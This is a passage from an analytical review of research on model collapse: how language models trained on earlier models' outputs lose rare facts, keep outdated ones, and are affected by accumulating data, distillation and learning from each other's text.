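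The theorem gives no rate of loss. It holds whether a lineage of models copies perfectly or loses everything in a single generation. It also doesn't measure how easy the information is to use. A blurred photograph contains at least as much information as any sharpened version that a program makes from it, but a person may be able to read the number plate only in the sharpened version. Turgeman and Tirer mention a similar result for classifiers, which can do better when a program first cleans up their inputs. Similarly, a teacher model may write out steps that human authors left implicit, and a small student model may learn from the teacher's text what it could not have learned from the human text. The student's answers may then be more accurate even though its training data contain less information about the world.

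Models need little further information to improve in some subjects. Theorems follow from axioms, so a series of models, each trained on the previous one's outputs, could in principle get better at mathematics without any fresh data.

The theorem also assumes that no further information about the world enters along the way, but in practice some often does. For example, developers who check a model's sentences against the facts and throw out the false ones add an arrow from W to D₁.

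### What disappears first

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, use research on how human languages change to study what shapes a lineage's text as it loses information about the world. In experiments on iterated learning, one person learns an artificial language from examples, the next person learns it from the first person's output, and so on. Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish proved that if the learners follow Bayes' rule, the language ends up reflecting their prior, which is what they expected before they saw any examples. If the same holds for language models, a lineage's text should come to reflect what is easy for models to learn.

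Guo and colleagues tested this with two models of about seven billion weights each, LLaMA-2 and Mistral, over ten generations. Each generation wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers fine-tuned a new copy of the original base model on them. Only the data passed from one generation to the next, so the damage could not have come from wear on the weights. (The base model had itself learned from human text, so this was not a closed chain of the kind in the theorem.)

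Among 50 grammatical constructions sorted by frequency, the rarest quarter kept 32 percent of its original entropy, a measure of variety, by the tenth generation, while the most common quarter kept 88 percent. Constructions that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions and sentences like "it was Peano who wrote it", lasted 4.2 generations on average. Passives and comparatives lasted 6.1, and basic patterns such as simple transitive sentences lasted 8.7. Irregular verb forms declined by 43 percent in English. "Wrung" had become "wringed" by the third generation, but "went" lasted until the tenth.

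Guo and colleagues connect the early loss of rhetorical questions with the view that models are better at producing correct forms than at using language for a purpose. Frequency may be a simpler explanation for much of this loss. They report a correlation of 0.73 between the logarithm of a construction's frequency and the number of generations it survived, so frequency accounts for about half of the variation in survival.

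Guo and colleagues also measured how systematically sentences with similar meanings had similar structures, and this score did not fall steadily. In LLaMA-2's text it rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by the third generation, above the average of 0.43 for human writing, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. They argue that the early rise was a real gain in structure and not just the removal of irregularities, because the score also rose when they started from artificially regular text. But that rise was only from 0.52 to 0.54, so removing irregularities may explain most of the larger rise.

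*Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* predicts that, for a very simple kind of network, generations that learn from generated data can settle on a stable and well-structured set of data. This result is more hopeful than collapse, but it is about structure. A lineage of models could keep producing well-structured text even after losing nearly all its information about Peano or Heron Loop.

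Counting how often something appears can also hide a loss. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, retrained a generator of small pictures of clothing and accessories for six rounds on a mixture of real and synthetic pictures, after disturbing some of the synthetic ones with random noise. At the end, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57 percent of their proper share. The noise had pushed pictures of other things across the line into "bag" while it scattered the real bags. Something similar might happen with words. A lineage might mention elms as often as ever, while fewer and fewer of its sentences contained anything true of elms and not of other trees. (Le's experiments, in the next section, test facts directly.)

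### Replacing the data or adding to it

Both calculations assumed that each generation's output replaces all earlier data. In practice, earlier data remain available after a model is trained. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) asked in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* what happens if synthetic data accumulate alongside the original data.

They worked this out for linear regression, in which a model learns to predict a number as a weighted sum of its inputs. Each generation learns from predictions that the previous one made, plus some random noise. Let σ² be the variance of the noise, d the number of inputs, and T the number of examples that each generation adds. The first model's error is then σ²d/(T − d − 1). If data replace each other, the nth model's error is n times as large. If they accumulate, it is larger by a factor of only

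1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²,

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645. The squares appear because the data from generation i make up only 1/i of the pool when they arrive. Their noise therefore shifts the fitted model by 1/i as much, and the error measure squares that shift.

| Generation | Error if data replace each other | Error if data accumulate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 |
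| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.64 |

Small language models behaved similarly. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained models with 9 million to 125 million weights from scratch on a collection of simple children's stories. Under replacement the models predicted held-out stories worse with each generation, and under accumulation they predicted them as well as before or slightly better. The larger pool was not the whole explanation, because models still deteriorated, though more slowly, when the researchers gave them equally large datasets that were entirely synthetic. (The "real" stories were themselves the work of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.)

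Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, extended the comparison to the settings that Shumailov and colleagues had used, including the bell curve. Under accumulation, the average variance tends to a fixed share of the original, sin(π/√n) / (π/√n), where n is the sample size. With samples of 100, a lineage that accumulates its data keeps more than 98 percent of the variance on average, however long it runs. They also fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 models on about 12,500 examples of following instructions, and again found collapse under replacement but not under accumulation.

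The data processing inequality helps to explain this. If the original data stay in the pool, every generation learns from D₀ directly and doesn't rely on its predecessor to preserve that information. Accumulation alone can keep later models from getting much worse, but it can't give them more information about the original distribution than D₀ contains. Turgeman and Tirer show for the bell curve that, when no fresh data arrive, the average squared error in the mean always stays between one and two times that of the first model.

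Training on an ever-growing pool takes more compute each generation, so Kazdan and colleagues also tried drawing a fixed-size sample from the pool for each generation. Errors were higher than with the full pool but lower than when each generation's data replaced the last, and they usually levelled off. This is reassuring about average error but less so about Heron Loop. After 100 generations of equal size, a sample as large as the original dataset contains only about 1 percent of the original sentences, so a fact that appeared in just one original sentence will usually be in the sample only if some model repeated it.

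When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image generators on photographs of faces, accumulation greatly slowed the decline, but the generated faces no longer seemed to include details such as glasses. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) also cites mathematical work by Barzilai and Shamir showing that accumulation avoids collapse only under certain regularity conditions.

### Strong model collapse and the quarrel over definitions

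A result known as strong model collapse seems to contradict all this. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), Dohmatob and colleagues proved that as little as 0.1 percent synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows.

A simple case shows how such a small share could matter. If one in every 1,000 thermometers in a network reads ten degrees too high, the average reading will be 0.01 degrees too high, however many thermometers there are. Random variation hides this error in a small network, but in a very large one the variation averages out and the 0.01 degrees is nearly all the error that is left.

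In this example the error stops falling, but it doesn't grow. Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed that error stays bounded, not that it goes to zero, so both results can be true. Consistent with both, Kazdan and colleagues found that a little synthetic data improved their models when real data were scarce, but any synthetic data made them worse when real data were plentiful.

Much of the dispute has this form, according to Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*. They went through 28 papers and found eight different meanings of "model collapse":

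- Error on real data rises catastrophically.
- Error rises at all, compared with training on real data alone.
- Error grows without limit over the generations.
- Variance shrinks towards zero.
- Additional data reduce error at a different rate than real data would.
- Whole clusters of the original data vanish or blur together.
- Rare content vanishes.
- Content appears that has no basis in the original data.

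The same lineage can meet some of these definitions but not others. In an earlier version of the OPT-125m experiment, perplexity rose, then fell, and levelled off at 12.5 to 50 percent above the first model's. This counts as collapse under the second and last definitions but not the third. In another experiment, researchers found that a standard measure of error for generated faces doubled by the fifth generation and then stopped rising. They called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the levelling off as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse.

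Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that the most alarming results come from unrealistic set-ups, especially replacement. For the lineage that copies frequencies, they calculate that the time until only one item is left grows in proportion to the sample size. They conclude that with web-sized datasets, humanity could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of collapse.

That conclusion concerns total collapse, which would indeed take an extremely long time, but rare items start to disappear in the first generation. Whatever the dataset's size, a fact that appears in it once has about a 37 percent chance of being absent from the next one. Schaeffer and colleagues expect some rare content to disappear even under realistic conditions, though they think it unclear how much and how quickly. On this point, researchers who doubt the danger of collapse and those who warn of it agree more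 than their papers' titles suggest. The loss of rare items is also the kind of collapse that matters most for what a lineage's words still track.

Xie and Hu's survey, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (August 2026), still describes collapse as inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, possible with even a small synthetic share, worse in larger models, and nearly impossible to recover from. The last two claims need qualifying. According to *Context Collapse*, larger models fare worse only below a certain size, roughly the point at which a model can fit its training data exactly. Recovery is impossible only for a lineage of models that has no access to the original data and gets no fresh data.

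### How much fresh data is enough

Turgeman and Tirer, writing in November 2026, give an exact condition for recovering the true distribution when it is a bell curve. Each round adds to the pool a batch that mixes fresh data with the current model's output, and nobody can tell which is which, as is often true of text from the web. The condition depends on a sum over all rounds, where each batch contributes its fresh fraction multiplied by its share of the whole pool. The fitted curve converges to the true one if and only if this sum grows without limit.

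If the batches are equal in size, batch number t makes up roughly 1/t of the pool. A constant 1 percent of fresh data then gives a sum of about 0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows without limit, so the lineage's error eventually disappears. This still holds if the fraction of fresh data shrinks towards zero very slowly, for example like 1/ln t. If it shrinks like 1/√t, the sum is finite and some error remains permanently.

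This is consistent with the thermometer example, because the thermometers were always wrong by the same amount, while the synthetic data here come from the current model, which improves as fresh data arrive.

The error may take a very long time to shrink, though. As long as less than half of each batch is synthetic, halving the squared error in the mean takes about twice as much data, just as it would with real data alone. At 75 percent synthetic it takes four times as much data, at 90 percent 32 times, and at 99 percent about 10¹⁵ times. The error can also grow at first. In simulations that began with 20 real samples and added ten per round, the error at 90 percent synthetic rose by 25 percent before falling. The results of an experiment with an image generator mostly matched the theory, but with a large synthetic share the pictures stopped improving at some point, which the theory does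 not predict.

*Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) treats a model as a list of probabilities for a fixed set of outcomes, and finds that a lineage settles into a stable region if the ratio of human to synthetic data exceeds a threshold. In *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, Wu, Zhou and Su (2026) study several models that learn from one another, and find that collapse depends on whether each model has a direct or indirect path to a reliable source.

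In Turgeman and Tirer's analysis, as in the other calculations here, the truth that the data describe doesn't change. But if the Penny Bridge closes after years of being open, a pool that keeps every old notice and answer will contain far more sentences describing it as open than as closed. Unless the sentences are dated and the model learns to use the dates, accumulating data protects old facts but makes the model slower to learn that some of them are no longer true.

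## Lost facts and outdated facts in chains of language models

A model can be wrong about the Penny Bridge because it has lost the notices about the bridge or because it has kept an old one. Most research on model collapse deals only with the first kind of error, since it assumes that the facts stay the same while models copy them. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, measures the two kinds separately in lineages of language models. Of all the experiments on recursive training, these come closest to testing whether later models reflect changes in the things their words are about.

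Le takes the distinction between lost and outdated facts from research on how cultures change. Joseph Henrich studied small populations that lost skills because each learner's copy was a little worse than the one before. Alan Rogers studied populations in a changing environment, where what people copy may no longer work even if they copy it perfectly.

### A recursion with three parameters

Let q(t) be the share of facts that generation t of a lineage has right. Le writes the next generation's share as

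q(t+1) = f + (1 − f) s (1 − u) q(t).

Fresh data supply a given fact to the new model with probability f. If they don't, the model can still learn the fact from its predecessor's text, but only if the predecessor had it right, the copying preserved it (probability s), and the fact has not changed in the meantime (probability 1 − u).

The value of f can differ from the share of the training text that is fresh. In one of Le's experiments, on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, fresh text supplied 15 percent of the rare words when it made up 10 percent of each training set, and 40 percent when it made up 30 percent.

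Suppose that f = 0.2 and s = 0.9, and that facts never change. A lineage that begins with every fact right has 92 percent right in the next generation and 86 percent in the one after, and eventually settles at

f / (1 − (1 − f) s (1 − u)) = 0.2 / 0.28 ≈ 0.71.

If one fact in ten changes between generations, so that u = 0.1, the plateau drops to 0.2 / 0.352, or about 0.57.

A second equation covers the share z(t) of facts for which the lineage has a value that used to be true and is now false:

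z(t+1) = (1 − f) s (u q(t) + z(t)).

A fact enters this group when a model copies it faithfully but the world has moved on. It leaves when fresh data correct it or when copying loses it altogether. With f = 0.2 throughout, the two equations give these long-run shares:

| Copying fidelity s | Rate of change u | Right | Stale | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 71.4% | 0% | 28.6% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 71.4% | 28.6% | 0% |
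| 0.9 | 0.1 | 56.8% | 14.6% | 28.6% |

The first two lineages are equally accurate, so counting right answers alone wouldn't distinguish them. But one has lost more than a quarter of its facts, while the other has kept all of its own but has outdated values for more than a quarter of them. The third row shows that, in this model, change makes facts outdated but doesn't increase the number lost.

If f is zero, the share of right answers falls towards zero unless copying is perfect and nothing ever changes.

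### Two thousand people who keep moving

To test this, Le invented 2,000 people with random, pronounceable names and assigned each to one of 50 cities. The training text gave their cities in sentences such as "X lives in Y" and "X took the train back to Y". The 200 most prominent people appeared hundreds of times in each generation's text, the next 800 a few times, and the remaining 1,000 about once. Between generations, each person moved to another city with probability u.

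The models were copies of OPT-125m, the small Meta model that Shumailov and colleagues had used. In the restarted lineages, every generation began from Meta's original pretrained weights, so only text passed from one generation to the next. In the inherited lineages, each generation continued from the previous generation's weights. After training, Le prompted the model with openings such as "X lives in", where X was a person's name, and recorded which of the 50 cities the model assigned the highest probability. An answer was stale if the person had lived in that city at an earlier generation but no longer did.

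With 30 percent fresh text, the averages over generations 6 to 10 were:

| Chance of moving, u | Restarted: right | Restarted: stale | Inherited: right | Inherited: stale | All text fresh: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | 0% | 65% | 0% | 55% |
| 0.05 | 20% | 2% | 55% | 5% | 53% |
| 0.1 | 18% | 3% | 50% | 8% | 53% |
| 0.2 | 15% | 5% | 40% | 14% | 52% |
| 0.4 | 12% | 8% | 28% | 21% | 53% |

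When nobody moved, inheriting weights was a large advantage. A restarted model learns about these people only from its own training text, so it loses any fact its predecessor had learned but didn't include in the text it generated. An inherited model adds what it learns from new text to what it already has. That is how it could do better than a lineage trained only on fresh text, in which half the people came up only about once per generation.

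When people moved, the inherited models also retained old addresses. As u rose, their accuracy fell about four times as fast as the restarted models' accuracy, and their lead shrank from 46 percentage points to 17. When one person in ten moved each generation, the inherited models were already slightly worse than the lineage with only fresh text.

Chance could account for more than half of the 8 percent of answers that were stale in the restarted lineages, though. The test forces a choice among 50 cities, and by the later generations at u = 0.4 a typical person has about three former cities. If a model spread its wrong answers evenly over the other 49 cities, about 6 percent of them would be former cities. The restarted models were wrong 88 percent of the time, so chance could produce stale answers a little over 5 percent of the time. The same calculation gives just under 3 percent for the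 lineage with only fresh text, where Le measured at most 3 percent. For the inherited models it gives between 4 and 5 percent, compared with the 21 percent measured, so they provide much clearer evidence that lineages preserve outdated facts.

Le also checked whether the recursion could predict these results. He estimated f and s from restarted lineages in the static world, set u to its known value, and predicted the changing worlds without further fitting. The recursion predicted accuracy well, with an average error of 2.3 percentage points for people who came up a few times per generation and 0.9 for those who came up about once. Its predictions of stale answers were off by 1.5 and 2.5 points, which is less impressive because those shares were mostly below 10 percent. It failed for the most prominent people, whose accuracy barely fell in the static world, so Le could not estimate f and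 s separately and some predictions were off by as much as 70 points. It also described the inherited lineages poorly, because inherited weights don't lose a fixed share of facts at each step as copied text does.

### Rare words in a moving literature

Le's experiments on vocabulary had different results. He first trained very simple models, which count sequences of up to three words, on Darwin's book or on *Moby-Dick*. With no fresh text, these lineages lost about four-fifths of their rare words in twelve generations. At every generation, the share that remained was within three percentage points of what random sampling, the process that removed Heron Loop from the record, would predict. But when Le restarted from the pretrained OPT-125m at each generation and trained it on Wikipedia text, the lineage still had 59 percent of its rare words after ten generations, compared with the 33 percent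 predicted from sampling alone. Something outside the chain of texts was restoring words, most likely the pretrained weights.

A reviewer suggested trying text outside OPT's pretraining data. Le collected 20,700 abstracts of language-processing papers posted to the preprint server arXiv between January 2023 and October 2026, all later than that data. Thirty percent of each generation's text was fresh. This time he tested the models themselves by measuring the probability they gave to words in human-written abstracts kept out of training, and compared it with the probability from a lineage trained only on fresh text.

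In the restarted lineages, the average shortfall was 0.48 nats for a rare word and 0.21 for one of the 1,000 most frequent words. A nat is a unit of information based on natural logarithms, so these shortfalls mean that the models typically gave a rare word about 62 percent of the probability it should have had, and a frequent word about 81 percent. Inheriting weights increased the shortfall for rare words to 0.83 nats, and it was still growing in generation 10, whereas in the restarted lineages it had levelled off.

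So inheritance helped with the invented people but hurt with the rare words, probably because OPT had learned many English words in pretraining, and repeated training on synthetic text could erode that knowledge. Pretraining had taught it nothing about Le's invented people, so it had no earlier knowledge of them to lose.

Le ran the same test with a new batch of abstracts in every generation, so the last models learned from papers written more than three years after the first ones. This made little difference. New papers introduce terms that a chain of models relying on old text will lack, but they rarely make the old text false. Outdated answers are therefore a danger mainly in subjects where new facts make old statements false, such as those about addresses, office-holders and bridge closures.

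These results come from a model with 125 million weights, so the percentages aren't estimates for current systems. Each invented person had only one attribute, and the moves were independent of each other. Le also ran only three lineages per condition in the invented world and four in the test on abstracts. In real text, a person's move also shows up in what people write about her job, her neighbours and her children's school, and a large model might combine these clues. Le predicts that fast-changing subjects will degrade first as synthetic text accumulates, but nobody has tested this with large models.

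### Fluent answers with fewer facts

Le's models could go wrong only by choosing the wrong city. Models that write open-ended text may also lose facts while still writing well. Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, repeatedly fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, on Wikipedia text in which the previous model had written 25, 50 or 100 percent of the passages. They tested each generation on history, geography, religion and general facts. In the first stage, accuracy held up. In the second, it fell while the answers remained confident and well formed. In the third, the model stopped following instructions and produced repetitive or garbled text. The second stage came late with 25 percent synthetic data, but within a few generations with 100 percent, and there the third stage followed.

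One of their questions was what had drawn the Spanish to the Americas, and it came with a passage about Hernando Cortés. In the lineage with 25 percent synthetic data, the original model gave the right answer, expanding Spanish territory, with a probability of 0.999. By generation 6, the model chose "escaping oppression at home" with a probability of 0.94 and generated the claim that the text explicitly said so.

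The three stages are plausible, but the evidence for them has inconsistencies. Keisha and colleagues list generation 0 as answering this question correctly in two conditions and incorrectly in the third, even though it is the same unmodified model in all three. The timing of the decline also depended on the prompt. Accuracy collapsed by generation 6 when the prompt included worked examples, but not until about generation 8 when it simply asked for a short answer. A model that fails a question may still have the fact in some form.

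In *Recursive LLM Degradation in Biomedical Question Answering*, Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) fine-tuned two small Qwen models four times in a row on 5,000 medical questions. In one condition, recursive training, each round after the first used answers by the previous model. In the control, which such experiments often lack, every round used the original human answers, so the effect of synthetic data could be separated from that of repeated training. In the larger model, with three billion weights, answers grew from 42 to 60 words under recursive training and shrank from 43 to 38 in the control. The share of diseases and chemicals in an answer that also appeared in the supplied research passage fell by 24 percentage points under recursive training and rose by 9 in the control.

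The longer answers therefore named more things the passage did not mention. This doesn't prove the answers were false. The researchers counted only exact matches, so "heart attack" would not match "myocardial infarction", and no medical expert checked the answers. They also had the models always choose the most probable next token, which discards unusual content, as beam search did for Shumailov and colleagues.

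An average score can hide losses too. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on school mathematics problems that the model had helped to generate. They then used a method from educational testing to estimate which skills the model had mastered from its pattern of right and wrong answers. Its estimated mastery rose in areas where it was already strong, such as problems about money, and fell in weak ones, such as algebra and scheduling. Luo and colleagues call this a polarization of competence. After five rounds with the same method of generating data, the overall score had fallen only from 78.3 to 78.0 percent. They attribute the polarization to a model's tendency, without guidance, to write too many problems of the kind it can already solve. The skill estimates are rough, since a language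 model decided which skills each problem needed. A stronger outside model also checked and corrected the answers before training, which makes the decline in weak skills more striking, because the model was learning from mostly correct answers.

Not every study finds damage. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, saw no loss of accuracy from synthetic text in a small fine-tuning test, but their text came from a single generation of models. It is also unclear whether larger models are more resistant. Bhandari and Lingthep found larger changes in their larger model, whereas Du, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training*, report that larger models tolerated more synthetic data. The latter paper wrongly describes the experiments of Shumailov and colleagues as a study of images, which is a reason to treat its findings with caution.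 Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues, in *Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs*, say the evidence is fragmented partly because researchers use different measures.

### What a stale answer is about

Le generated the names at random, so they refer to nobody. But suppose they belonged to real people, and one of them, Tavo Merin, had moved from Leeds to Porto. A later model answers that Tavo Merin lives in Leeds. This answer is false because he now lives in Porto, and outdated because it used to be true. We can call it false or outdated only if the name still refers to him.

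Counting stale answers therefore can't show that reference has failed. In this case, the assumption that the answer is still about Merin seems safe. On Kripke's picture, the chain of uses still leads back to him, and on Evans's theory, he is still the source of the outdated information. The model has failed to track a change in the facts, since its answer stayed the same after Merin moved.

Stale answers and random wrong answers both fail to track the facts, and they lower accuracy equally, but a reader can learn more from a stale one. The old address carries information about Merin, and someone who knew that the model was two generations behind could use it to work out where he lived then. A city that the model picked because it had lost the fact carries no information about him, since the model would have picked the same city wherever he had lived.

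A model may also give the current answer while still accepting the old one. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught eight models invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and then trained them on text that gave a different cure but never denied the old claim. The models gave the new cure when asked for it, but when asked whether each cure was correct, they often said yes to both. A model like this could name Porto as Merin's home and also confirm that he lives in Leeds. Le recorded only the most probable city, so his figures would not show this.

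### When a name goes missing

In the recursion, a fact is missing when a generation has no value for it. Le's test never produced a missing value, because even a model with no information about Merin had to favour some city. The test also supplied Merin's name, so it measured what the model could do with the name, but not whether the model would ever have used it unprompted.

If no later model in the lineage ever prints "Tavo Merin", the name can't fail to refer in those models' output. The lineage has lost the name and with it the ability to mention Merin. This is a serious loss for anyone who might have learned of him from a model, but it isn't a loss of reference, in which models would still use the name but it would no longer refer to him.

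A model's words can refer to a person even if its lineage has lost all information about him, because a user can supply the name. If a user asks where Tavo Merin lives and the model replies that Tavo Merin lives in Rome, the model has taken the name from the question, and the user's use of it traces back to Merin. The reply is then a false statement about Merin, even if nothing in the model's weights concerns him. Evans could probably accept this, because he allowed that the man who joined the pub conversation about Louis was asking about Louis XIII at the time.

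However, the model has no lasting representation of Merin if none of its internal states respond to him in particular, apart from a temporary one while it processes the question. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that a state must carry information about a thing to represent it. After a complete loss, no state carries information about Merin, so the representation is gone, and it would be misleading to say that it has merely stopped referring to him.

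However, a model may retain information about a fact that it can no longer recall. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a model on two sets of invented biographies and then only on biographies of new people, whose details overlapped with those of one set. Recall of the other set collapsed, partly recovered although those biographies never reappeared in training, and later declined slowly. The new training had shifted the internal states for all the old facts in the same direction. This disrupted recall but left the differences between those states mostly intact, and when the researchers removed the shift, the collapse disappeared. Davidson and colleagues likewise found that after training on unrelated facts, models could often recognise an answer that they could no longer produce.

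If a model stores a fact but cannot express it, whether later models keep the fact depends on whether they receive the model's weights or only its text. If each model starts from the previous one's weights, the fact may stay hidden for a while and then reappear. If each model instead starts from the original weights and learns only from the previous one's text, the fact is lost, however well the previous model stored it.

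A model that has lost a fact sometimes answers with facts about another subject. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), researchers trained a model on twenty facts in sequence, then examined earlier facts on which it failed every question. Of 327 wrong answers, 225 contained material from a fact it had learned later. One such error would not change whom a name refers to, but on Evans's theory enough of them could, as with Ida Maren and her cousin.

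Lost names can also reappear by accident. Le built his names from a fixed set of syllables, so a later model could put "Tavo Merin" together again after the lineage had lost it. On the causal-historical theory, the new string would not refer to Merin, because it has no more connection with Merin than the ants' trail had with Peano. Someone counting names in the model's text would still record it as a recovery. There is a stronger case that the rare words that returned in the Wikipedia lineages kept their old reference. If they came from OPT's pretrained weights, as Le thinks, their history still leads back to people who used them.

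## What a student model takes from its teacher

Le's recursion represents copying with one number, s, the probability that a fact survives from one generation to the next. What survives depends partly on what developers train the student to match, which may be the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next word or only the words the teacher generated.

### Matching probabilities or matching text

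Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave distillation its name and its usual form. Let p(w) be the probability that the teacher gives to w as the next word after some passage, and q(w) the probability that the student gives to it. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

D = Σ p(w) log [p(w) / q(w)],

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same, and positive otherwise. The full loss averages D over every position in the training text.

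If the developers have only the teacher's text, the loss at each position is −log q(v), where v is the word the teacher wrote there. Averaged over everything the teacher might have written, this equals D plus a quantity that doesn't depend on the student. So with unlimited text sampled from the teacher's probabilities, the same student minimises both losses.

With limited text, reducing D and training on the teacher's text can move the student's probabilities in opposite directions. Suppose that after "Tavo Merin lives in" the teacher gives Leeds a probability of 0.6, Porto 0.3 and Rome 0.1, while the student gives them 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Reducing D lowers the student's probability for Leeds and raises it for Porto. But if the teacher writes only one sentence, it will probably name Leeds. Training on that sentence raises the student's 0.8 even further, because the sentence doesn't show that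 the teacher gave the other cities a combined probability of 0.4.

Full probabilities also protect rare content. If the teacher gives a name a probability of one in 1,000 at a certain point, 1,000 sampled continuations have a 37 percent chance of never including it, as with Heron Loop. A student that receives the probabilities gets the name every time. This advantage shrinks if developers save space by storing only the teacher's few most likely words at each position. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) describes this common practice. Models that learn from web pages never get the probabilities.

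Given a photograph of a BMW, an image classifier may assign "garbage truck" a tiny probability and "carrot" a far smaller one. Hinton and colleagues used this example to explain that small probabilities are useful because their ratios show how the classifier groups things. To make such ratios count in training, they divided the scores behind the probabilities by a "temperature", which makes the probabilities more even. At a temperature of 20, odds of a million to one become about two to one.

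In a test on handwritten digits, a large network (the teacher) made 67 errors. A smaller one (the student) made 146 when it learned only from the correct labels, and 74 when it also had to match the teacher's softened probabilities. A student trained this second way, but without any images of 3s, still recognised 87 percent of the 3s in the test. That rose to 98.6 percent after an adjustment to one number that had made it answer "3" too rarely. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the teacher's probabilities, which reflected how much other digits resembled one.

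### When the student is more accurate

A student that matched its teacher perfectly would be as accurate as the teacher. To be more accurate, it has to avoid some of the teacher's errors, and the best-understood way to do so is to learn from several sources whose errors differ.

Suppose three sources answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 80 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. The majority is therefore right 89.6 percent of the time. If the sources always make the same errors, the majority is right only 80 percent of the time. In an intermediate case, all the sources share a misconception about one question in ten and err independently on the rest:

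| Number of sources | Independent errors | Shared misconception on one question in ten | All errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 86.9% | 80% |
| 11 | 98.8% | 90.0% | 80% |

In the intermediate case, no number of sources can take the majority above 90 percent.

Training a student on all the sources' text can have the same effect as taking a vote among them. The student learns to give each answer a probability that reflects how many sources gave it, so if it always outputs its most probable answer, it outputs the majority's. *Transcendence* (2024) proved a result of this kind and used it to explain how a model trained on the games of chess players below a certain rating could play better than any of them.

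In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 on paragraphs about fictional people and places from simulated experts, each of whom had only 20 percent of the facts right. With 100 experts, the model answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly, because the wrong answers were scattered over many alternatives and the right one was usually still the most common. But when the model drew its answers at random according to its probabilities, it was hardly more accurate than a single expert. So when models are trained on text that earlier models generated this way, the individual sentences don't carry the accuracy gained by combining many experts.

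Abreu and colleagues point out that people who know little about a subject often have the same misconceptions. A model can still outperform its sources if each writes mostly about what it knows, because the better-informed answers then dominate on each topic. A model may also combine facts that no single source had together, such as who designed a bridge and where that designer was born.

Language models are not very independent sources. *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2026) lists the published training data of several well-known models, and many of them include the same web collection, Common Crawl. A false sentence there could cause the same error in all of those models. Averaging the outputs of several models can, however, reduce errors that come from the randomness of training. Hinton and colleagues trained ten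 speech-recognition networks on the same data from different random starting weights. One network labelled 58.9 percent of short stretches of sound correctly, the average of all ten labelled 61.1 percent correctly, and a single student distilled from that average reached 60.8 percent.

Outdated facts are especially likely to be shared errors. If three teachers all finished training before Merin left Leeds, their outputs will all place him there, and a student trained on the majority answer will give the same outdated answer with high confidence.

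### Learning from one another's text

Vu and colleagues also studied models that keep learning from each other. They gave one model a private set of science questions and another a private set of school mathematics problems. In each of 15 generations, both models wrote text, and the researchers fine-tuned each on a mixture of that text, its own private data and a shared collection of books.

Two copies of Llama 3.2 1B, one trained on science and the other on mathematics, exchanged synthetic training data. When half of the training data was synthetic, the science model's loss on mathematics (how badly it predicts the test answers) fell from 2.0 to 1.4, and the mathematics model's loss on science fell from 3.7 to 3.0. Each model stayed about as good at its own subject. Without the exchange, both got worse at the other's subject. When all the data was synthetic, both still improved at the other's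 subject, but the mathematics model's loss on mathematics rose from 1.2 to 1.9.

Information that only one developer collected can therefore reach other models through published text. This is consistent with the data processing inequality, because the teacher's private data are a second source of information about the world. However, the teachers wrote their text in response to prompts from the private collections, which is a more direct route than web pages usually provide. A lower loss may also partly reflect familiarity with the form of the answers, so it doesn't measure how many facts the student learned from the teacher.

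The models' outputs also became more alike. The cosine similarity between embeddings of their answers to science prompts rose from 0.73 to 0.88, where 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction. Without the exchange, it fell slightly to 0.70. Some of this increase is expected when models learn from each other, since two models that both learn the right answers will agree. But if they also learn the same wrong answers, a third model that learns from both gains less from averaging them.

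Whether a model benefits from another model's text also depends on how the two are related. In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) had four models each generate about five million tokens without a prompt, then fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on each collection. The student improved most when trained on its own text, and second most on text from Qwen2.5-7B, a larger model of the same series. Text from Qwen3-8B, which is more capable but was trained differently, helped less. Text from a Llama model helped least and often made the student worse.

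A Llama student did no better on the Qwen text than on its own text, so the Qwen text wasn't simply better. The text's predictability didn't matter either, because two collections that were almost equally hard for the Qwen student to predict had opposite effects on its reasoning scores.

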